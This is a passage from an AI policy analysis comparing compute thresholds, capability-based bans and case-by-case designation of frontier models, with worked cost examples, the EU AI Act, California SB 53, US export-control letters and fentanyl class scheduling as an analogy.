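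The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, advised lawmakers to choose a measure that suits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare startups can use revenue or staff numbers, while a law against misuse should consider tests of the abilities that criminals want. The report also recommended letting officials replace the measure itself, not just update the number. It warned against ordinary measures of company size, since DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build an influential model. Three months later, California's legislature still chose compute and revenue for SB 53, though it followed the report's advice on revision by requiring a yearly review.

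The usual defence of compute thresholds is that compute is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler argued this from the start, and Bommasani and colleagues say compute works best that way if lawmakers use it at all. Kumar and Manning make the same argument, even though they forecast that the filter will capture more models every year. They suggest that governments either lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff, or remove some models from scope.

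Using compute as a first filter answers the complaint about harmless models better than the complaint about missed ones. If the filter catches Larkfield's forty-language prose model, someone can test it at the next stage and clear it. If Wren stays under the threshold, it never reaches that stage. A compute filter therefore needs another way to include small models, such as the Commission's power to designate them. It also needs a real second stage, which the EU's exceptional rebuttals and California's self-set capability thresholds provide only in part.

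### A class defined by dangerous traits

A law can define the models it covers by the abilities that worry legislators instead of by compute. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar did this in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they announced on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled three weeks later. It has not become law.

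*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, that anyone could easily modify to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules.

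The bill would also ban systems that fall short of superintelligence. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them would be banned. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions.

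The sponsors argue that waiting until superintelligence exists would be too late. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar said that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He also said the bill would not pause all AI and he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

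Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The best evidence for this is that the sponsors wrote in their own press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list. It is debatable whether METR's doubling "greatly" accelerates research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

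The charge is right about the text, but a bill that pauses advanced AI is meant to stop the leading companies, so it covers their current models on purpose. The over-inclusion that matters is among less advanced models, because the bill sets no test, passing score or minimum size for the traits it lists. Heron and Wren would both fall under the ban for hacking, and catching Wren is an advantage over any compute threshold. But Larkfield's prose model can write a convincing lie in forty languages, so on a literal reading it has the capacity to deceive humans. So does nearly every chatbot, including small ones that people run on their own laptops, and the bill also covers possession.

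A ban also needs more precision than a duty to report. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize compute thresholds but still prefer them to a qualitative test with many parts, which they think would leave companies too unsure of their legal position. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for acting but asked for "a more measured approach". In November Casar himself proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. That bill would focus on one trait, but legislators would have to define it carefully, because the current bill uses the phrase once without defining it.

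The list would work better if the law named a test and a score for each trait, so that bluffing in a card game would not count as deception but finding new flaws in a bank's software would count as hacking. Officials would need tests they trust. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but say it is still an open question which evaluations are trustworthy.

### What a designating authority misses

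An authority that names models one at a time can test Wren and leave the prose model alone, but only if it examines them, and it cannot examine many models. According to Brundage and colleagues, a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI in January 2026. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and the UK's AI Security Institute had just over 100 technical staff. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast included at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

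Evaluators choose which models to test partly by expected risk and partly by what they hope to learn, but they also depend on developers to give them access. Brundage and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators, that developers such as Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent, and that no Chinese model was known to have had independent testing before release. An authority relying on this work would know most about the companies that cooperate, so it could end up designating mostly their models.

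Even with legal powers, an authority depends on the developer for most of its evidence. Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to documents is not enough, because companies judge what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that they made these judgments. If Larkfield stopped testing Wren after two days because the early results looked mild, its report could be accurate and still mislead the office. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, which would help but would also take staff. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism in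 October that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

Officials may also fail to act on a danger they know about. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had seen much of what was wrong before it failed. Choosing a target also carries a political risk that applying a threshold does not. When officials singled out Anthropic in the June 2026 letters and published no criteria, people quickly suspected an ulterior motive. Even if such suspicion is unfounded, officials who fear it may avoid naming a well-connected firm.

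Thresholds involve politics too. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the EU and the United States set thresholds a factor of ten apart without explaining either. But a legislature choosing 10^26 cannot easily predict which companies will exceed it in three years, so a threshold is a clumsy way to favor particular companies. A threshold's errors are also easier to see, because anyone who knows the rule can look for dangerous models below it, as critics did with DeepSeek. A designating authority rarely publishes the names of the models it decided not to examine, so outsiders cannot count the dangerous ones it missed.

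### Comparing the costs

The two methods make different errors, so comparing them requires a weight for each kind. Suppose 6 of 100 models are risky. A threshold covers 30 models, including 5 of the risky ones. An authority reviews 10 models and correctly designates 4 as risky. Burdening a harmless model and reviewing a model each have a weight of 1, and missing a risky model has a weight of M.

| | Threshold | Designation |
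|---|---|---|
| Models with duties | 30 | 4 |
| Needless burdens | 25 | 0 |
| Reviews | 0 | 10 |
| Risky models missed | 1 | 2 |
| Total cost | 25 + M | 10 + 2M |

The threshold costs less than designation when 25 + M is less than 10 + 2M, which is when M, the cost of a missed model, is more than 15. If a missed model costs 10, the threshold costs 35 in total and designation costs 30. If it costs 20, the totals are 45 and 50. The threshold can therefore cost less overall even though only one in six of the models it covers is risky.

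The result depends heavily on the duties. If covering a model means a short report with a burden of 0.2, the threshold's total is 5 + M, which is lower than designation's for any value of M. If it means months of waiting with a burden of 3, the total is 75 + M and the break-even rises to 65. Drift also changes the result. If the burden is still 1 but the same line covers 60 models a few years later, still including 5 of the risky ones, the threshold's total is 55 + M and the break-even is 45.

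When the duties are expensive, the threshold is useful as a filter. All 30 models above the line file the short report, at a total cost of 5 for the 25 harmless ones. The authority then reviews all 30 and imposes the heavy duties only on the 5 risky ones. The total cost is 35 + M, much less than the 75 + M of imposing the heavy duties on all 30, and less than the cost of designation alone if M is more than 25. This assumes that the reviews are always right and that the authority can manage three times as many.

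The filter still misses the sixth risky model, which is one of the 70 below the line. Ten more reviews of models picked at random from those 70 would have a one-in-seven chance of finding it, so they would be worthwhile only if M were above 70. A tip from a whistleblower or an outside researcher that pointed to the right model would cut the search to a single review.

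## Avoiding a threshold and avoiding a designation

A developer may keep a model below a threshold on purpose. Suppose Larkfield plans a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations, then cuts it to 9.5 × 10^24 to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25. This is avoidance, which means staying outside a rule through a lawful arrangement that the company would not have chosen without the rule. If Larkfield does the original run and tells nobody, it breaks the law. If its engineers find a better algorithm that needs only 9.5 × 10^24 operations, and would have used it anyway to save money, Larkfield has neither avoided the rule nor broken the law.

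A regulator who knew only how much compute a model used could not tell whether the company had trimmed the training run to stay under the threshold or had used a better algorithm, but the two call for different remedies. Inspections can catch a company that hides a run, and a clause against deliberate avoidance might catch one that rearranges its training to escape the law. Neither helps with better algorithms, which call for a new threshold. Most of the small, capable models that compute thresholds miss are probably small for reasons unrelated to the law. Larkfield, for example, made Wren small because small models are cheap to run.

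Avoidance can also be what legislators want. If a tax on sugar leads a drinks company to use less sugar, the tax has worked. Compute thresholds could work the same way if, as Heim and Koessler expected, developers who cut compute end up with weaker models. Avoidance does harm when a company can reduce the quantity that the law measures without reducing the danger.

### Stopping short of a line, or stepping around a name

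The argument that thresholds invite avoidance holds only if companies know where the threshold is, staying below it costs them less than the duties would, and they can reduce the measured quantity without giving up much of what they wanted from the product. All three conditions were true of the banks that held down their size to stay under the Dodd-Frank thresholds.

For AI developers, the first premise is true wherever the threshold is public. The second depends on the duties. California mostly requires large developers to publish documents, and a company that plans to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to shrink it to avoid publishing them. A ban or a long wait for a licence would give it a much stronger reason to do so. The third premise has become more plausible since 2024, because better algorithms, better data and more compute per answer can make up for a smaller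 training run.

When an agency doesn't announce its threshold, companies such as Larkfield cannot aim just below it. This is the best argument for the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409. Developers can still learn something about the threshold from each answer officials give about a model under development. They can also guess. After the restrictions on Mythos, any developer could work out that strong hacking ability would attract attention. A cautious company might then keep its models further from dangerous capabilities than a published threshold would have required, while a less scrupulous one might tell officials as little as possible.

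Once an agency designates a product, the company knows exactly what the decision covers. The company can escape if the decision covers only that product, a slightly different one would serve customers as well, and it can make the new one faster than the agency can designate it. The agency is then playing whack-a-mole, as in the title of *The Digital Markets Act and the Whack-A-Mole Challenge* (Franck and Peitz, 2023), which studies the EU's rules against circumvention.

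How often this happens depends on how easily a company can change its product. Apple could not easily replace iPadOS, with all its users and apps, to escape a designation. AI developers often release new versions for ordinary reasons, so a narrowly worded decision might not cover a new version even if the developer was not trying to avoid it.

### What AI laws count

Whether a company can avoid a compute threshold depends largely on which compute the law counts toward it. The European Commission says in its guidelines that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves. It can therefore close a gap by revising the guidelines, without waiting for new legislation.

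Under the guidelines, a provider that creates a model by merging the weights of other models must add up the compute used to train them all, so splitting the training between models does not reduce the total. Merging two models trained separately with 6 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 operations would produce a model with a total of 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A model kept inside the company can also fall under the Act, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others.

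Other rules exclude compute that nobody could count reliably. A provider does not have to count the compute that produced publicly available machine-written data, because it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. The exclusion for a distilled model's parent, which keeps Wren below the threshold, has a similar practical justification. The American state laws do not mention merging or distillation, so developers have to work out whether these count as "other material modifications".

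Fine-tuning by another company raises a different difficulty, because the European Commission has described its one-third test in two ways. Under its guidelines, using more than a third of the original compute is an indication that a modification has changed a model significantly. Under its *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider "specifically when" it exceeds that amount. The second version is easier for small companies to follow, but it also makes stopping just below a third legally safer, even if the change has made the model much more dangerous.

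Companies could also divide the work among affiliates (companies under common ownership). The EU guidelines treat later development by or on behalf of the provider as part of the same model. If a sister company of Larkfield adapts Heron, the Commission would have to decide whether that company was acting for Larkfield. One important factor is who controls the model's weights. California and New York combine affiliates' revenue for the $500 million test, but their definitions of a frontier model do not specify whether to combine affiliates' compute.

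A recent American rule on AI chips has a more developed ownership test. Existing controls focused on where exporters physically shipped the chips, so a company in a restricted country could rent the same computing power from a data centre elsewhere. The Commerce Department issued the rule in November 2026 to stop companies from getting around the controls this way, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls.

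The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in restricted countries. It also requires data centres and exporters to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An AI law could use similar ownership checks to add up the training compute of a parent company and its subsidiaries.

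Nobody appears to have published evidence that a developer kept a model below a compute threshold to avoid regulatory duties. This is only weak evidence that avoidance doesn't happen, because it would be hard to detect. Economists found that banks avoided size thresholds by comparing the reported sizes of many institutions. But only dozens of AI models are near the compute thresholds, and Epoch AI's estimates of undisclosed compute are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be on either side of the EU's threshold.

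A single model just below a threshold does not prove that its developer was trying to avoid it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B fell slightly below the EU's threshold, but the company released it almost a year before the associated duties began.

The EU asks providers below its threshold to monitor their compute but not to report it. If a small change in the law required a one-page notice for any model above half the threshold, officials could see whether models clustered just below the full threshold.

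### When a new version is the same model

An authority that designates a model must decide which later versions the designation covers. Suppose the Commission designates Wren on 1 March. On 10 March, Larkfield retrains it slightly and calls the result Wren 1.1. In April, the company adds a classifier that blocks some requests but does not change the weights. In June, it releases Sparrow, a model trained from scratch that performs the same tasks better.

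If the decision defines a model by its exact weights, Wren 1.1 is already outside it. If it defines a model by name, Larkfield can escape by choosing another name. If a model includes everything its provider develops from one pre-training run, the March and April versions still count as Wren, but Sparrow is a new model. If the decision defines a model by its capabilities, it covers Sparrow too, but it also covers every equally capable rival, which makes it a class rule.

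The European Commission uses the pre-training run to determine whether a changed model is still the same model. This prevents Larkfield from escaping a designation by making cheap changes to Wren, because a new pre-training run usually costs far more than fine-tuning. But Wren was cheap to train, and the protection is weaker for small models like it. If Sparrow also stayed below the compute threshold, the Commission would have to decide separately whether to designate it.

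The US Commerce Department identified models by name in its June letters about Anthropic. On 12 June, Howard Lutnick required a licence for "the Mythos or Fable models", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Bloomberg took this to mean Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the phrase has no version number. Read literally, it would cover a future Fable 6 but not the same model under a new name.

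The exemption two weeks later was narrower. It let listed organisations use "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If Anthropic had released a safer update of Mythos that weekend, its trusted partners might have needed a licence for the update but not the original.

Even the number of models was open to dispute. In their letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), the four House members wrote that the action concerned "a single AI model". That is reasonable, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but under a definition based on weights, Lutnick could not have freed one before the other.

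Lutnick relied on promises from Anthropic to cover successor models. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, his letter of 30 June lifting the controls stated that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for current and future releases. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. This arrangement covers a renamed successor better than a list of names would, but it binds only Anthropic, and the specific terms are secret.

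Executive Order 14409 avoids much of the problem by relying on a test, so officials could test Sparrow like any other model, whichever models it was derived from. Wren 1.1 is a harder case because the White House text does not specify whether an update needs a new determination.

Even if no developer tries to avoid the rules, users can also switch to a product the authority has not named. According to Spencer Fane, Lutnick's June letter left out the weaker models that could reproduce Amazon's results, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. Mayer Brown suggests the department may have been trying to control offensive abilities rather than AI models in general. If so, naming models was a rough substitute for describing those abilities.

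### Fentanyl and its variants

US drug regulators went from listing variants of fentanyl individually to banning them as a class. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use for severe pain and dealers sell illegally. It is in Schedule II of the federal list of controlled drugs because it has recognised medical uses. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs without an accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used to add fentanyl variants to the schedules one at a time. Each listing named a particular molecule, so someone could alter it slightly and sell a drug that was not on the list.

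Prosecutors could still bring cases over unlisted drugs, because federal law can treat an "analogue" as a Schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a listed one. But they had to prove the similarity in each case, which made the analogue rule a standard in Kaplow's sense. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* reports the Justice Department's complaint that such cases raised "complex chemical and scientific issues". Some synthetic drugs might also fail the test because their effects are unpredictable or resemble those of several kinds of drug.

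On 6 February 2018 the DEA temporarily placed a class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). The class covers substances that differ from fentanyl by certain changes to the molecule. A chemist can check whether a substance belongs to the class from its structure, without finding out what it does to people, much as an engineer can add up training compute without testing a model. The HALT Fentanyl Act, which became law in July 2025, made the scheduling permanent and kept the same definition (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

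GAO, Congress's audit agency, studied the temporary ban in 2021. It found that law enforcement was encountering fewer fentanyl variants that the DEA had not listed individually. Officials credited the ban with reducing the incentive to invent new ones. The argument about naming predicts this decline, but GAO did not determine its cause.

Sentencing figures are also hard to interpret. According to the Congressional Research Service, 126 federal trafficking cases involving fentanyl analogues ended in a sentence in the 2019 fiscal year, and only 2 of them involved substances in the class. In 2020, 1 of 122 did, though several more cases were pending in 2021. Supporters of the ban can argue from these figures that it deterred dealers, and critics can argue that it was hardly needed. The figures start a year after the ban, so they cannot show what changed.

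A subcommittee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) heard that deaths from fentanyl-related overdoses had continued to rise despite the temporary ban. It would be unfair to blame the class definition, because ordinary fentanyl was already illegal to sell on the street. Sentences for trafficking fentanyl itself rose from 895 in 2019 to 3,639 in 2024, when there were roughly ten times as many as for analogues.

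Street drugs also changed in ways that the class cannot cover, because its definition is based on one molecule's structure. Nitazenes are powerful synthetic opioids with a different structure from fentanyl, so the DEA has had to schedule them separately. A 2026 GAO report on emerging street drugs describes rising deaths from fentanyl mixed with veterinary tranquillisers such as xylazine and medetomidine, which opioid overdose reversal drugs do not counteract. Dealers are adding these tranquillisers to fentanyl, not replacing a banned variant with them, so their spread is poor evidence that the class ban pushed dealers to other drugs.

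Critics objected that the class takes in harmless substances. GAO agreed that it could include some with unknown medical uses or an unknown risk of abuse. Researchers can still study these substances, and the DEA had approved all 28 who applied since 2018, but they reported problems such as the time approval took. More seriously, over 100 civil rights groups were concerned that the ban would expose more people to mandatory minimum sentences. In 2021 the administration proposed a faster way to move substances to a lower schedule once scientists found them less dangerous, which would have dealt with part of the problem.

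The DEA also kept naming individual variants after it banned the class. In 2023 it began the process of permanently scheduling seven that the temporary ban already covered, according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. This duplication had some value while the class ban could expire, because a permanent listing would have remained in force.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. A laboratory can identify a molecule by its fixed structure, but nobody has a similar way to identify a dangerous model. Drug dealers are also anonymous, whereas the leading AI developers are well-known companies that deal with the same regulators every year, so they have more to lose from obvious evasion. Over-inclusion also has different consequences. If a class rule catches a harmless model, its developer might have to file a report, while a harmless substance in Schedule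 I could contribute to a prison sentence.

### Drafting against avoidance

Lawmakers can prohibit arrangements meant to avoid a threshold. Under Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the user and turnover thresholds. The Commission can still designate a company that does this, and it can demand any information it needs when it suspects such a split.

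Suppose Larkfield's assistant has 50 million EU users, and the company divides it into a home version with 30 million and an office version with 20 million. Neither has the 45 million users that the presumption requires. If Larkfield made the split to escape designation, the Commission can designate it anyway. If families and offices wanted different products, the clause does not apply. Because the outcome depends on the reason for the split, the Commission's power to demand internal plans and emails matters as much as the prohibition.

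The EU's AI Act has no matching clause for its compute threshold and relies instead on counting rules and designation. A clause modelled on Article 13 could stop companies from dividing one training effort among several affiliates or products. It would not help with the trimmed run at the start of this section, because Larkfield trained a smaller model rather than dividing a larger effort, and a law that punished a company for using too little compute would be hard to defend.

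A successor clause deals with the other kind of avoidance, in which a company replaces a named model with a similar one. A decision about Wren could cover any model that Larkfield develops from Wren or offers as its replacement, unless Larkfield shows that the new model lacks the ability that led to the designation. Sparrow would then be covered from the start. The authority would not have to repeat its whole investigation, and Larkfield could still get a harmless successor exempted. The clause should probably expire after a year or two, because otherwise one decision about Wren could eventually cover everything Larkfield sells. It would not apply to an equally capable model from another company, which only a class rule or a new decision could cover.

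Lawmakers can also add a reserve power to name whatever a class rule misses. The November chip rule extends licence requirements to five countries with a high risk of diversion, and lets the Commerce Secretary add more. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP, so a company that trims a training run to just below the threshold cannot be sure of avoiding designation.

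The threat of individual designation deters providers from avoiding the threshold less than it might, because the duties begin only when the provider learns of the decision. Suppose the duties would cost Larkfield €10 million over a model's life, and trimming the training run to avoid them would cost €3 million in lost quality. If the Commission designates the trimmed model halfway through its life, Larkfield pays €3 million plus half the cost of the duties, or €8 million in total, so trimming saves €2 million even if designation at that point is certain.

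With a penalty equal to the duties it had escaped, Larkfield would pay €13 million if the Commission designated the model and €3 million if it didn't, so trimming would be worthwhile only if the chance of designation was below 70%. But the penalty would be unfair to a company whose model was small for ordinary reasons, so the Commission would have to prove why Larkfield had trimmed the run.

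## How quickly each method reaches a new model

If the European Commission designates a model halfway through its life, the model has gone without the heavier duties for the first half. Delay can also do damage later, so it helps to measure three periods. Coverage time runs from the start of training until a model has duties. Correction time is how long it takes to release a harmless model or add a dangerous one that the law missed. Revision time is how long it takes to change the test itself, for instance by raising a compute threshold. California's law covers new models very quickly but is slow to revise its test, while individual designation tends to be slow to cover models and quick to revise its test.

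### Before training, after training and after release

Larkfield settles its plan for Osprey on 1 March, trains the model from April to late May and releases it in June. A compute threshold can apply in March. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe what a developer knows about its compute at each stage. Three to twelve months before training, it has a rough parameter count and an upper limit set by the chips it will own. In the last weeks before training, small trial runs make the estimate much more accurate. Once the developer commits its chips to the final run, it can be confident of the total, and it has not yet spent most of the money.

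The study recommends notifying the Commission at this moment, but one passage places it between a few days and two weeks before training, and another places it three to four weeks before. Either way, the regulator would know about the model long before it is finished, since the study says large runs typically take two to six months. Because a developer that trains continuously has no such moment, the study suggests that its duty to notify should begin when it adopts a training plan that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

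A capability threshold cannot apply until there is a model to test. Larkfield could test a half-trained Osprey in early May, but its score might rise a great deal by June.

A user threshold is the last method to apply to a new model. If Osprey gains five million EU users each month after its June release, it reaches 45 million the following March, a year after Larkfield settled its plan. A model that a company keeps for its own staff never reaches the threshold, although Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that the AI Act may still cover it. The delay does less harm with dangers such as model biases, which become a systemic problem only with wide use, according to *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*.

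Individual designation has no fixed place in this order. An authority could name Osprey in March if it knew enough about the plan, but it usually needs a test result or an incident first.

### How long the decisions take

| | Time to cover | Time to get out |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, model above 10^25 FLOP | No decision needed | No deadline for the Commission's answer |
| AI Act, model named by the Commission | No deadline | Six months before a first request, then no deadline |
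| California, SB 53 | No decision needed | Only by changing the law |
| DSA, first 19 services | Under 10 weeks after user numbers were due | A year below the threshold |
| DMA, Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds | Nearly 13 months | Any time the facts change, with a review every 3 years |
| Dodd-Frank, MetLife | 17 months in the final stage | 15 months, through a court |
| Export-control letter, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days after release | 18 days |

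The DSA decisions were quick because the companies had already counted their users. The Commerce Department was quick because it issued the letter first and worked through the evidence with Anthropic afterwards. In the two slowest cases, the authority had to build an argument about one company before it could act.

In California, correcting a mistake about one model takes as long as revising the definition, because only a new definition can release a harmless model or add a dangerous one. The EU has separate procedures for releasing a harmless model and adding a dangerous one, but neither has a deadline.

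### Who can move the line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a legal measure that supplements or updates parts of an EU law without reopening the whole law. Under *Article 97*, the Commission must first consult experts named by each member state. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months, and it ends early if both say they won't object. A new threshold adopted on 1 February 2027 would normally take effect around 1 May, or around 1 August with the extension. Drafting and consultation would take additional time before adoption.

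That is faster than amending the Act in the ordinary way, though perhaps not by much. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act's key duties*, reported that on 3 December 2025 EU governments were already questioning the plan to postpone some of the Act's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which carried out the postponement, is dated 8 July 2026. So the amendment took at least seven months, even though lawmakers faced an August deadline.

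The Commission has had its quicker power all this time, but the threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans in September 2025. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and experts including the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside.

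Some of the delay may come from disagreement about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Erben and colleagues proposed raising it to 10^26 because they thought the current threshold would cover more models than officials could examine, many of them old ones that probably pose no systemic risk. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, and a single number cannot account for both trends. They suggest setting the threshold to cover the ten to twenty most advanced models and using other tools for small, capable ones, which in the EU means designation.

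Someone has to keep raising a compute threshold as training runs grow. The study estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, so a threshold meant to cover the same few leading models has to double about every six months. The study suggests reviewing it twice a year. Setting the threshold automatically, for instance at a tenth of the largest known training run, would avoid these reviews but give developers some control over it. If the largest known run used 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 10^26. A company that then revealed a run of 5 × 10^27 would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and exempt all its own models between the old and new thresholds.

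A threshold that changes often also makes planning harder. A developer that starts a six-month training run just under the threshold could be above a new, lower one before the run ends. The study therefore recommends that regulators publish the range in which they expect the next threshold to fall.

California takes longer to revise its rules. The Department of Technology recommends changes each year, but an analysis by the California State Assembly noted that these are only guidance, so legislators have to pass a bill to adopt them. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, and it took effect three months later. If a bill followed the same schedule, a change the department recommended on 1 January 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. At fourfold annual growth, the largest training runs would be four times bigger by then.

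California had considered a faster arrangement in *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed. The bill would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with a new board's approval. In SB 53, legislators kept the yearly review but reserved the decision to change the definition for themselves. The baseline standards that the governor proposed in November 2026 would bypass the threshold instead of changing it.

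An amendment can be quick when political agreement already exists, as it did when New York replaced the spending test in its RAISE Act within about three months. South Korea sets its threshold in a presidential decree, so the government can change it without a vote in parliament. The US agencies behind the classified benchmark can presumably change the passing score whenever they agree to, and developers might not find out.

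An authority that designates models individually has little need to update its criteria on a schedule. The criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act refer to benchmarks and the state of the art without fixing a score, so the Commission can judge a 2028 model by 2028 standards without amending the annex. The Commission is limited by the number of cases it can finish.

### Thirty models and five decisions

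An authority that runs four cases at once, each lasting nine months, would finish a little over five a year (4 × 12 ÷ 9). If 30 new models a year need a decision, its backlog would grow by about 25 a year. To keep up, it would have to run about 23 cases at once or finish each one in seven weeks.

These figures are invented but plausible. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began. That would be nine people for each of the four cases. The Commission took longer than nine months over Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. The forecasts by Kumar and Manning imply about 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and about 40 above 10^25. Erben and colleagues' forecasts for the number above 10^25 by August 2026 had bounds running from 25 to 2,007, a range too wide to help much in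 planning how many people to hire.

The leading developers release models much faster than such an authority could judge them. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. By September, less than three months later, the administration had reviewed another OpenAI model, Astra. A nine-month investigation of Fable 5 that opened on its release day would end in March 2027. Much of the backlog would disappear without a decision because companies would withdraw models before the authority examined them.

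An authority need not decide every case where a class rule already covers the big models, as in the EU. Designation is then only for models below the threshold, and perhaps a handful of those a year give real cause for concern, so five decisions might be enough. This argument is much weaker where designation is the only way to bring a model under the law, because no duties apply to any model the authority does not designate.

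The authority also has to choose which models to leave alone. If six of the thirty are dangerous and it picks five at random, it should expect to find one of them. Picking well means looking at all thirty. If one team needs a week and a half to screen a model, thirty models take 45 weeks, about a full working year for that team. The other three teams finish four cases a year. With good screening, most of those four might be dangerous models, compared with one in five under random selection, but at least two dangerous models would still go undesignated. The authority also has to defend its choices to the companies it picked. The best defence is to publish its criteria for taking a model first, such as a score on a hacking test, but those criteria are themselves a class rule for ordering its queue.

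### What speed costs in accuracy

Singer and colleagues describe the general problem as an evidence dilemma: lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but they leave people exposed if they wait. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma because its duties produce evidence for later decisions.

A compute threshold applies quickly because it ignores most of what matters about a model. On 1 March nobody knows whether Osprey will be good at hacking, or whether the training run will work. Larkfield would struggle to show that a model is harmless before it exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that Larkfield could compare Osprey's design with those of existing models. This is reasonable, but the comparison would be weak evidence about a new model.

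An authority that decides quickly makes more mistakes, and how much harm they do depends on how long they take to correct. Suppose that it can decide in one month and be right 80% of the time, or take nine months and be right 95% of the time, and that each model stays in use for a year. The quick method is better at covering dangerous models, because the developer of one would have duties for an average of 8.8 months (80% of eleven months), compared with 2.9 months under the slow method (95% of three).

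The quick method is worse for harmless models. It would burden each of them for an average of 2.2 months (20% of eleven), compared with less than a week under the slow method. The quick method's average falls to 0.6 months if a company can get a mistake corrected within three months, but it is at least 1.2 months with the AI Act's six-month wait before a first request.

Extra time doesn't always make a designation more accurate either. The last stage of the MetLife case took seventeen months, and a judge still threw the designation out. More time helps only if officials use it to collect evidence they would otherwise lack. The developer of an AI model holds much of that evidence, so a power to demand test results in the first week may be more useful than another six months of study.

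## Hearings, reasons and review by courts

An authority that decides in a month leaves a company little time to respond. How much opportunity it must give the company to be heard depends largely on whether it is naming one party or setting a rule for many. American courts made this distinction more than a century ago in two disputes over property charges in Denver.

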